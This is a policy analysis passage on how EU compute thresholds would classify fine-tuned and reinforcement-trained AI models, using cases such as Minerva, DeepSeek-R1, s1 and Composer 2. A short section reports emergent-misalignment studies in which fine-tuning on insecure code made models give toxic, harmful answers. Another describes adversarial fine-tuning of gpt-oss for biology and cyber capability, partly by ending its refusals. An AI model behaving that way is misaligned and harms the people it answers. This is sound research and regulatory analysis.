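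### Minerva at three sizes

Google's Minerva models provide a natural experiment with modifications large enough to interest a regulator. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, continued the training of three PaLM models, Google's general language models of the time, on the same mixture of mathematical web pages, scientific papers and a little general text. The parameter counts were 8.63, 62.5 and 540.35 billion. The amounts of added data differed, at 164, 109 and 26 billion tokens, so the compute for each modification was:

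8B: 6 × (8.63 × 10^9) × (164 × 10^9) ≈ 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP

62B: 6 × (62.5 × 10^9) × (109 × 10^9) ≈ 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP

540B: 6 × (540.35 × 10^9) × (26 × 10^9) ≈ 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

The compute shares in the table below assume that each PaLM model was originally trained on about 780 billion tokens. A somewhat different figure would change the percentages but not their order, as long as it was similar for all three models. MATH is a set of school competition problems, and GSM8k is a set of easier word problems.

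| Model | Compute added | Compute share | MATH score | GSM8k score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 21% | 1.5% to 14.1% | 4.1% to 16.2% |
| 62B | 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 14% | 4.4% to 27.6% | 33.0% to 52.4% |
| 540B | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.3% | 8.8% to 33.6% | 56.5% to 58.8% |

The two measures rank the modifications in opposite orders. The change to the largest model took ten times as many FLOP as the change to the smallest, but less than a sixth as large a share of the original compute. An absolute threshold of 5 × 10^22 FLOP would cover only the 540B model, and a relative threshold of 20% would cover only the 8B model. All three changes exceed the April draft's figure for ordinary duties, and none reaches one third of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos say the fine-tuning used under 10% of the training compute for all the Minerva models, but if the 780 billion figure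 is right, that is true only of the largest.

The MATH results can support either ranking, depending on how improvement is measured. The 8B, 62B and 540B models gained 12.6, 23.2 and 24.8 percentage points, in the same order as the FLOP. But the 8B model's score rose more than ninefold, the 62B model's about sixfold and the 540B model's less than fourfold, in the same order as the shares. The ninefold increase looks less impressive because the 8B model could solve almost nothing before. On GSM8k, neither FLOP nor share predicts the gains in points, since the 62B model improved most and the 540B model hardly at all.

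The two larger models allow a rough estimate of a, because they gained almost the same number of points on MATH. The 540B model has 8.6 times as many parameters as the 62B model but used about a quarter of the tokens, and therefore twice the compute, which gives an a of about 0.66. The true value is lower if the 62B model would have reached a similar score with fewer tokens, and higher if the 540B model could have matched the 62B model's gain with fewer. Lewkowycz and colleagues describe the 540B model as highly undertrained compared with the other two, so it might have gained considerably more with an equal amount of data.

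Repetition explains little of the difference. The smallest model, the 8B, went through the 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical text about four times, while the largest did not complete one pass. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* reports that a first repeat helps almost as much as new data and that later repeats help less. The 8B model's extra passes therefore probably helped somewhat, yet it gained only half as many points.

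### Which exponent fits which change

For continued pre-training on data similar to the original, the best assumption is that a is about 0 when the base models were trained on equal amounts of data. When the amounts differ, a model trained on more tokens needs more additional tokens for the same proportional improvement, and a relative threshold allows for that. This is the Commission's strongest case for a relative threshold, but this kind of modification is also the least likely to give a model an unexpected new ability.

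For training that teaches a specialised skill, the evidence suggests intermediate values of a. Minerva suggests about two thirds, and the reinforcement learning experiments suggest 0.3 to 1 for a modest cut in errors. If a is two thirds and the original data are equal, the compute needed for a given change rises with the cube root of the base model's compute. A base model trained with 1,000 times as much compute would need a trigger ten times higher. An absolute threshold would leave the trigger ten times too low, and a relative one would set it 100 times too high, so the absolute threshold is closer on these figures. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from training on mathematics, and the reinforcement learning results hint that a falls as models grow, which would favour a relative threshold for the largest models.

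If the concern is a fixed level of ability, such as competence at a dangerous task, the relevant values of a are above 2. A larger model needs less compute to reach that level, and may already be there before any modification. A relative threshold therefore allows the most compute to people modifying the largest models, who need the least. None of these experiments measured the removal of safeguards, for which the exponent could have yet another value.

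Google could have gotten a cleaner estimate from Minerva without a new method by testing all three models after the same 26 billion tokens, and again at several points along the way.

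## How much capability modifications add for their compute

Modifiers use many kinds of training, and a compute threshold works across them only if modifications that use more compute usually change a model more. The published cases offer little support for this, whether compute is measured in FLOP or as a share of the base model's training compute. Some of the largest gains took a few percent of that compute or far less, while some modifications that used very large amounts of compute improved one skill and not much else.

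### A reasoning model for a few percent of the compute

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. The company built it on its own base model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token. According to DeepSeek (2024), V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

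*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives a similar figure, 2.9 × 10^24, using its own formulas. Training took 2.78 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips.

DeepSeek (2025) first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. In each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program scored them for correctness and format. The model's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training took 101,000 chip-hours. R1, which combined fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks, took another 46,000. The total of 147,000 chip-hours is 5.3% of what V3 took, and cost $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

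The share of operations is probably lower, because chips run less efficiently when they generate rollouts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, assumes chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pre-training. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so at 5% to 20% of that speed R1 would have taken between 2.6 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1% to 3% of V3's compute. That is at least eight times the April figure for ordinary duties, but less than a tenth of the one-third trigger.

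Since DeepSeek trained both models, the July guidelines would treat R1 as a later stage of V3's lifecycle. But V3's weights are public, so another company could have done the same training on them without becoming a provider under the one-third criterion.

R1's gains were large in some fields and small in others. DeepSeek compared it with the chat version of V3 on 20 benchmarks, and R1 scored higher on 18. The score rose from 39.2% to 79.8% on the AIME math competition, and from 59.1% to 71.5% on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it rose only from 88.5% to 90.8%, and R1 was slightly worse than V3 at following formatting instructions. The score for fixing real software bugs rose from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because each attempt takes a long time to evaluate.

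These comparisons probably understate the change from the base model, because DeepSeek had already trained the chat version of V3 on outputs from an R1-series model. Leaked test questions could have inflated the scores, since AIME 2024 took place before V3's July 2024 training data cutoff and DeepSeek acknowledges that its filters could miss paraphrased questions. But R1's gain was almost as large, from 43.2% to 78.8%, on a Chinese mathematics olympiad that DeepSeek dates after the cutoff.

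### Gains from a thousand examples

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller gain from almost no compute. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which costs about $12. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, as the Commission's annex assumes, the training used 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

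The fine-tuned model solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 8. When the researchers also made it generate more reasoning before answering, which takes no further training, it solved 17. An exam with 30 problems is a noisy measure, but scores also rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on 500 other competition problems, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA result suggests that the benefit extended somewhat beyond mathematics, the subject of most of the questions the researchers had collected.

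The choice of examples mattered more than the amount of training. Training on all 59,000 questions the researchers had collected brought no substantial further improvement. When they instead picked 1,000 at random, only for variety, or only for the length of the reasoning, the model did about 30% worse on AIME on average. Two other models with 32 billion parameters were each trained on 17,000 reasoning examples, and they scored 43.3% and 63.3% on AIME.

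DeepSeek went further, fine-tuning several models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated during R1's development. The examples contain 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. This took between 1.7 × 10^21 and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then scored 72.6% on AIME, and between 3.6 × 10^21 and 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model. DeepSeek was a modifier here because other companies had trained the base models. Under the April draft, it would have become the provider of the modified Llama but not of the modified Qwen, although it used the same data on both.

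All these models benefited from compute that does not appear in the modifier's total. The reasoning in the 1,000 examples came from one of Google's Gemini models, which also took compute to train. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for this by assuming a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Even with ten times the compute, the fine-tuning by Muennighoff and colleagues would be far below both thresholds.

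### Measuring a gain in units of compute

Points on different tests are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore translated improvements into training compute. Suppose a developer trained a model with compute C, and an enhancement raises its score on some test. The researchers estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score, assuming efficient training in both cases. The compute-equivalent gain is

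C′ ÷ C

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved performance on that test as much as using five times the training compute would have. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Heim and Koessler's five- to twentyfold figure draws on these estimates.

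A modifier who uses exactly one third of the original training compute raises the model's total compute by a factor of 1.33. If the extra training were of the same kind as the original, the scaling law behind Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% threshold implies that prediction error would fall by about 4%, a modest general improvement. The same amount of compute is far more than specialised training needs to improve the model in one field by as much as several times the original compute would.

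The compute used for an enhancement was a poor guide to the size of the gain. Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine took about 0.1% of the original training compute and brought a gain of more than 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Teaching another to answer questions with a web browser took about 0.01% and brought a gain of more than 13. Minerva's additional training in mathematics and science took about 10% and brought a gain of more than 67 in mathematics, but only about 5 in science and engineering. Davidson and colleagues observed that larger gains tended to require more compute, but some of that compute is used each time the model answers rather than during training.

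The same enhancement can also produce very different gains on different tests. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions took 0.31% of its original training compute. The compute-equivalent gain was more than 3,900 at following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tasks, but many others showed no gain. A high compute-equivalent gain on one test therefore does not mean that the model has become as capable overall as one trained with that much more compute.

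Davidson and colleagues drew on results from other papers and ran no experiments. They could often establish only a lower bound on the gain from an enhancement, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. Several of the enhancements, such as asking a model to think step by step, do not change its weights, so no modification trigger would cover them. They are still evidence of how much unused ability a model can have.

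Pistillo and Villalobos plotted test scores against training compute for the Minerva, Bloomz and Flan model families, before and after fine-tuning. Bloomz and Flan had been fine-tuned to follow instructions. They say all the modifications used less than 10% of the original compute, which is doubtful for the smaller Minerva models. They conclude that fine-tuning can have a significant effect, particularly on narrow tasks, but usually does not raise general ability much. They also cite an exception, in which further training with a different mixture of objectives drastically improved a model's performance using only 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute, too little to meet their own 15% threshold.

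### Changes in conduct

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves without making it more skilled. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models then began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The training was otherwise similar, so the content and framing of the examples made the difference.

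*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the same effect in larger models. It used the same data to train two GPT models and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. It then asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers. All four models behaved worse after training on insecure code, even though the Qwen training changed only low-rank adapters.

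If the training set had 10 million tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on it once would take about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the April figure for ordinary duties. Removing a model's safeguards also generally takes far too little compute to reach either threshold.

These changes in behaviour can be easy to suppress. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, found that further fine-tuning on a small number of correct examples was enough, though this may not work for other kinds of misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misbehaviour varied a great deal between test questions, and that signals inside the original model could predict some of the variation. The original provider might therefore be able to foresee part of the change, which would weaken the case for making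 the modifier responsible for it. But these signals are still far from enough to predict what any given fine-tuning will do.

### Expensive modifications with limited gains

In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled adversary who could spend millions of dollars on chips but could not train such a model from scratch. At the earlier price of about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, $1 million would buy 10^24 FLOP, more than 300 times the April figure for ordinary duties.

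Even after extra training on a large budget, the modified model did worse overall than o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time of the study, and o3 was itself below the level OpenAI classes as "High" capability. In biology, the modified model was at most slightly ahead of the best existing open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers also concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field.

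"Limited" here mostly describes the comparison with other models. The modified model improved substantially over its own starting point on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same training, so they may have underestimated what those models could do. OpenAI was also testing its own product before deciding whether to release it.

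The most useful explanation for a regulator is that gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so Wallace and colleagues expected improvements in specific areas but no dramatic change in general ability. The base version of V3 had had no reinforcement learning, which left much more for R1's training to improve. The same compute, whether measured in FLOP or as a share of original training compute, can have a much larger effect on a model that has never had a certain kind of training than on one that has, and neither the absolute nor the relative threshold takes this into account.

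The training that turned Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2, at about three times the base model's compute, is the clearest case of a modification with a very large share. Cursor measured both models on three programming benchmarks:

- On CursorBench, which uses real tasks from Cursor's own engineers, the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%.
- On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, it rose from 47.3% to 61.7%.
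- On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug-fixing in several programming languages, it rose from 65.1% to 73.7%. But Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 in its own set-up, which would leave almost no improvement.

The first result may partly reflect how well the model fits Cursor's product, since Cursor trained it with the same tools it uses in the test. Cursor published no comparison outside programming, so these results don't show whether Composer 2 lost some general ability, as models in Springer and colleagues' experiments did.

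An earlier pair of Cursor models gives a rough idea of how quickly returns diminish. According to Digital Applied (2026), which quotes Cursor's announcement, Composer 1.5 had 20 times as much reinforcement learning as Composer 1 on the same pre-trained model, and its post-training took more compute than the pre-training. If most of that post-training was reinforcement learning, Composer 1 used at least about 5% as much compute as the pre-training. By Cursor's measurements, scores rose from 38.0% to 44.2% on CursorBench, from 56.9% to 65.9% on SWE-bench Multilingual, and from 40.0% to 47.9% on Terminal-Bench. These gains are real but small for an increase that would take a modifier from far below the one-third trigger to three times the trigger.

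### New ability or ability the base model already had

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it use the ones it has more reliably. The usual test is to let the model try each problem several times. If it has a probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of getting at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is

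1 − (1 − p)^k

For example, a base model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 90%, the model becomes much more useful, but it could already find the answer. Several studies cited in Cursor's report found that reinforcement learning raised the average score, while the best-of-k score, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, stayed flat or improved little.

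Cursor found that both scores rose while it trained Composer 2, and concluded that the training had widened the range of problems the model could solve. Epoch AI likewise argues that more reinforcement learning lets models perform tasks they previously could not do, however much compute they used to answer. But DeepSeek wrote that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. The examples that Muennighoff and colleagues used fit that view. Only about 54% of them reached the correct answer, so the model seems to have learned to reason at length more than it learned mathematics.

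The s1 experiments also show why the distinction may matter little to users. Muennighoff and colleagues let the original Qwen model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still scored below the fine-tuned model. If a model is right in only a few of 64 attempts, users who can't tell which attempts are right gain little from them.

The dispute matters for who should be responsible. If a modification mainly draws out existing ability, the original provider could find that ability by training its own model in the same way before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which would support leaving the risk assessment with the provider. If large amounts of reinforcement learning create abilities that the base model lacked, the provider has less chance of finding them, and the case for making the modifier responsible is stronger. That would favour a threshold, but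 the evidence does not suggest that new ability begins at any particular share.

### When the modification outgrows the base model

R1 was fairly close to the 1% that Heim and Koessler considered usual in 2024, but Cursor's models are far above it. Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026 on the same Kimi K2.5 base, according to *Model Drop* (2026). Its compute share is therefore 85 ÷ 15, or about 570%, nearly twice that of Composer 2.

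*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) offers one reason to expect more such cases. It examines how a developer with a fixed compute budget should divide it between pre-training and reinforcement learning. When the budget is small, almost all of it should go to pre-training, because reinforcement learning achieves little with a weak starting model. As the budget grows, extra pre-training brings diminishing returns, so reinforcement learning should get a larger share. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

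If modification uses 32% of the total compute, its compute share is 32 ÷ 68, or 47%, which is above the one-third threshold. If the pattern holds for large models, a well-funded company could cross the threshold just by dividing its compute efficiently. Modifiers have an even stronger incentive to put compute into modification, because somebody else has already paid for the pre-training. But the exact proportions may not carry over, because a model with 20 million parameters is more than a thousand times smaller than the models companies modify commercially.

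There is little other evidence on current ratios. Few developers disclose them, as Cursor does, and Cursor's figures come from a company that specialises in one profitable skill. The figures do confirm the Commission's expectation that more modifications would reach the one-third threshold, and they suggest that the criterion will mainly cover commercial developers that do their own large-scale training.

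### What each threshold would have covered

The table below applies both thresholds to the main cases. It treats each modification as the work of a company other than the base model's developer and assumes that the modified models are still general-purpose. The April column refers to the ordinary duties, which began at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The shares for the Qwen model assume that Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens.

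| Modification | Compute added | Compute share | Measured gain | April figure reached? | One third reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32-billion-parameter model | About 2 × 10^18 FLOP | Under 0.0001% | No skill gain measured; worse conduct on general questions | No | No |
| s1 | 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP | 0.0004% | AIME: 26.7% to 50.0% | No | No |
| Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples | 1.7–2.5 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.05–0.07% | AIME: 72.6%, compared with 26.7% for Alibaba's own chat version | No | No |
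| Bloomz and Flan | Not stated | Under 10% | Higher scores, particularly on narrow tasks | Depends on the model | No |
| Minerva 540B | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.3% | MATH: 8.8% to 33.6% | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.3–1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 1–3% | AIME: 39.2% to 79.8% | Yes | No |
| gpt-oss worst case | About 10^24 FLOP per $1 million | Unknown | Slightly ahead of other open models in biology, at most | Yes | Unknown |
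| Composer 2 | Over 3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the base took at least 10^24 | About 300% | CursorBench: 36.0% to 61.3% | Yes | Yes |

Composer 2 is the only model that the one-third criterion definitely covers, and its documented gains are confined to programming. The April figure also covers R1, but largely because V3 is a big model. It narrowly misses the Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples, even though that model gained more on AIME than R1 did. It would cover the bank that trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of financial documents, which is probably a smaller change.

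Pistillo and Villalobos argue that fine-tuning with little compute rarely raises general ability, which supports setting a high threshold. They also point out that the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024. A threshold low enough to cover s1 would also cover a great many of those. Most of the table supports their argument, since the modifications that used the least compute improved mainly mathematical reasoning or no skill at all. R1 is the important exception, because it improved on 18 of 20 benchmarks, including tests of science, programming and writing, and that is hard to describe as a narrow improvement.

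The one-third threshold is also only an indicative criterion, so the Commission could still treat a company that produced something like R1 as a provider. But it would then have to use its discretion for nearly all the modifications with large gains in the table.

For the ordinary duties, missing these cases does limited harm. A training summary for s1 would describe 1,000 questions, and Muennighoff and colleagues published all of them anyway. Missing them matters more for systemic risk. If a company trained a base model the way R1 was trained, and the base model had taken 10^25 FLOP, the same 1% to 3% share of compute would add between 1 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The April draft required a modifier of such a model to assess systemic risk only above 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the July trigger is slightly higher, so under either rule the company could improve reasoning by a similar amount without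 having to assess the resulting model.

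## What is counted and who can know it

A modifier can apply an absolute threshold if it knows how much compute it used for its own training. For a relative threshold, it also needs to know the base model's training compute, which that model's developer may never have published. Both figures depend on which operations are counted, because a training project involves a lot of computation besides the training itself.

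### Two definitions of training compute

In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model belongs in that class, it is the cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

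| Computation | Ordinary model | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Training passes that update the weights | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Apparently does not count | Counts |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer reuses | Unclear | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Does not count |
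| Training the teacher model in distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training reward models, which score outputs in reinforcement learning | Does not count | Does not count |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | Does not count | Does not count |

Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the cumulative total includes the compute for all 100. But the Commission excludes failed experiments in generating synthetic data if the developer discards the results, so a developer that keeps none of the samples may not have to count any of that compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer uses on the way to the finished system, because narrower rules let developers leave out large parts of their work.

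It is not obvious which definition of training compute a modifier should use. The Commission defines the term for a model but not for a modification, and its section on modifiers refers readers to a paragraph about enforcement instead of the definition. The natural reading is that the base model's class determines how to count both the base model's compute and the modification's. Under that reading, a modifier that uses more than one third of an ordinary base model's compute has to count again, cumulatively, to find out whether the new model is above 10^25 FLOP. The modifier could end up with two totals for the same training run.

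### Reinforcement learning with and without its rollouts

The difference between the definitions matters most for reinforcement learning. The model generates rollouts at a cost of about two operations per parameter per token, and then trains on them at a cost of about six. Suppose a model with P parameters generates G tokens and trains once on a fraction f of them:

compute without generation = 6f × P × G

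compute with generation = (2 + 6f) × P × G

Modifiers often discard some rollouts. For example, a method that learns by comparing attempts at a problem learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. The following table shows how the count changes for a 32-billion-parameter model that generates 1 trillion tokens.

| Fraction of tokens used for training | Without generation | With generation | Ratio |
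|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.3 |
| Half | 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.7 |
| A quarter | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.3 |
| A tenth | 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.3 |

In a larger run, counting the compute used for generation can determine who is a provider. Suppose the original developer trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier then generates 8 trillion tokens of rollouts and trains on half of them. If generation isn't counted, the modification takes 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 27% of the base model's compute. If it is counted, the total is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 44%.

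The Commission does not mention rollouts in the annex, but it treats generating synthetic data as part of the broader, cumulative definition, which suggests that the narrower one leaves it out. On that reading, the modifier in the example stays at 27%, because its base model does not pose systemic risk. A regulator could argue instead that rollouts contribute directly to parameter updates, since reinforcement learning cannot update anything without them. If the base model did pose systemic risk, the rollouts would very probably count as private synthetic data.

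The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model but does not say whether to count the compute used to score rollouts with it. If the reward model is as large as the model being trained, scoring adds roughly two more operations per parameter for every token generated.

An absolute threshold has the same problem, since it also requires counting the modification's compute. A relative threshold has a further problem, because leaving out the compute used for generation lowers the count for a reinforcement learning modification but barely changes the count for a typical base model. Most of the base model's compute comes from pre-training, which both definitions count in full.

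### Adapters

Training a low-rank adapter skips the update calculations for the frozen weights, so it takes roughly 4PD operations instead of 6PD, where D is the number of training tokens.

If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and another company trains it on 6 trillion more, the second company's compute share is 40% with full fine-tuning and 27% with an adapter. The company becomes a provider only if it uses full fine-tuning, although the data are the same. It can also merge the finished adapter into the original weights, so the two modified models can look alike from the outside.

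The Commission does not mention adapters either, but its general method is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each, which gives 4PD for adapter training. A modifier that uses the 6PD formula overstates its compute by 50%. An extremely narrow reading of "directly contributing to parameter updates" would count only the operations on the adapter's weights, usually less than 1% of the total. That seems wrong, because the adapter's updates depend on passing the data and the error signal through the frozen model.

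The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a company that saves money by training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones does not reduce its compute share.

### Distillation

Distillation creates the largest gap between the compute a modifier counts and the compute that went into the result. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took at most about 0.07% of the base model's compute. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens of examples would have taken roughly another 3 × 10^20 FLOP, not counting any discarded samples. But training V3, the model R1 was built on, had taken 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If that counted towards the modification, the total would be about 95% of the base model's compute.

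According to Casper and colleagues, the European Commission's draft counted teacher models. The July annex excludes them. The Commission confirms in its FAQ that a developer has to include the compute used to generate private synthetic data in the cumulative total, but not the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

If a teacher model's training compute counted in full, the small s1 experiment, which learned from 1,000 examples of Gemini's reasoning, would probably pass the one-third threshold. Using a million examples would hardly change the total. A modifier would also need to know the training compute of a closed model. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a tenfold allowance that avoids this, but ten times DeepSeek's fine-tuning compute would still be under 1% of the Qwen model's compute.

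Casper and colleagues would generally count the compute used to train a teacher model, but exempt existing resources that anyone can obtain for free. Someone who fine-tuned a model on published R1 outputs would not have to count R1's training compute, but DeepSeek would. This rule is more workable because a company can usually find out how much compute it used to train its own teacher. However, Casper and colleagues wrote their principles for developers in general, and left open how regulators should treat further training of an open model that is already above a threshold.

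Their main example is also weaker than it looked. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of R1, which helped to train V3's chat version, and they argue that this hides large costs. By DeepSeek's later figures, including R1 would add only about 5% to the budget.

An exemption for public resources also lets developers reduce the compute they count by releasing resources they made themselves. For example, a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token needs about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens. Under the annex, a developer has to include that compute in the cumulative total if it keeps the data private, but can leave it out if it publishes the data. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should still have to count resources that they themselves released recently, for example in the six months before development began. The Commission has no such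 rule for data, but it does count the compute used to produce reused weights toward the cumulative total, whether or not the weights are public.

### Estimates that may be 30% off

Providers can estimate compute by any method as long as they document their assumptions and, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The European Commission allows this because developers may have to estimate their compute before training ends. It still wants notifications about systemic-risk models to give compute to two significant figures.

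For an absolute threshold, the consequences are simple. A modifier that reports 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP may actually have used between 2.3 and 4.3 × 10^24. For a relative threshold, the two errors can compound. If a modifier reports a compute share of exactly one third, the extremes are

lowest share = (0.7 ÷ 1.3) × 1/3 ≈ 0.18

highest share = (1.3 ÷ 0.7) × 1/3 ≈ 0.62

A modifier would have to keep its reported share under 18% to be certain of staying below one third. If the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier could add no more than 2.7 trillion, rather than 5 trillion.

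These are worst cases, and some errors cancel. In continued pre-training, the same parameter count appears in both terms, so a mistake in it does not affect the share. The modifier also knows how many tokens it added. If only the base model's compute is uncertain, a reported share of one third corresponds to a true share between 0.26 and 0.48. The errors do not cancel when the modifier uses a different kind of training from the base developer, as is common with reinforcement learning.

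Errors can also be larger than 30%. DeepSeek published enough about V3 to estimate its compute in two ways. The token count gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 2.78 million chip-hours give 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips achieved 50% of their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its examples. The token-based estimate is more reliable here, and it implies that the chips achieved about a third of their peak speed. A modifier that used 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP would be a provider under the first estimate, because that is 42% of V3's compute, but not under the second, where it is 29%.

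Chip-hours are even less reliable for estimating compute in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI puts chip efficiency in this training at 5% to 20% of peak speed, so the same number of chip-hours can correspond to a fourfold range in FLOP. A modifier can narrow this range by measuring the efficiency of its own chips, but it can't measure the chips someone else used to train the base model. The 6PD formula ignores operations that grow with the length of the text. The Commission treats these as negligible for large models, but they may matter in long programming sessions.

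The rule relies heavily on modifiers' best judgement. A modifier near the threshold benefits from a low estimate of its own compute and a high estimate of the base model's. The base model's developer, however, may prefer a low estimate if its model is close to 10^25 FLOP. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to explain each estimate and exemption in an itemised report, so that a regulator could at least see where the numbers came from.

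### Who has the base model's figure

Providers must include the compute they used in the technical documentation they keep for the authorities. The European Commission's summary of what companies building on a model must receive lists the model's intended tasks, architecture, parameters and training data, but not its compute. Because of the open-source exemption, the base models that are easiest to modify often come with neither set of documents, and modifiers have no legal right to the compute figure they need.

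In the 2025 consultation, FIZ Karlsruhe proposed that developers of open-source models publish each model's training FLOP if regulators relied on compute. The figure would be included in the usage information that developers must publish to qualify for the exemption. The institute argued that this would not burden developers, because they already have the figure.

Endal, Vcric and colleagues, a group of compliance professionals, warn in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (2025) that modifiers may be unable to estimate the threshold reliably without help from the original provider. One company they describe, which sells chatbots based on GPT-4, struggled to get the documentation it wanted from OpenAI. However, neither that company nor the other one in their article changed a model's weights, so these cases don't show how often a modifier cannot complete the calculation.

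The available figures on disclosure are only indirect. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI has identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that may have been. For nearly two in five of these models, specialists could not confidently say that the compute exceeded 10^23 FLOP. The count includes closed models, so the proportion for open-weight models could be quite different. Estimating a model's compute to within 30% is also much harder than being confident that it exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

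A modifier does not always need to know exactly how much compute the base model took. If it adds 10^23 FLOP to a 70-billion-parameter model, it stays below the one-third threshold as long as the base model took more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which corresponds to about 710 billion training tokens. Developers now train even small models on many times that amount, so the modifier can be fairly sure it is below the threshold. Secrecy about the base model's compute mainly affects modifiers close to the threshold.

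### When the base model's compute is unknown

The European Commission adopted a relative threshold to treat models equally regardless of size. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the base model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses an absolute threshold instead. This threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other base model.

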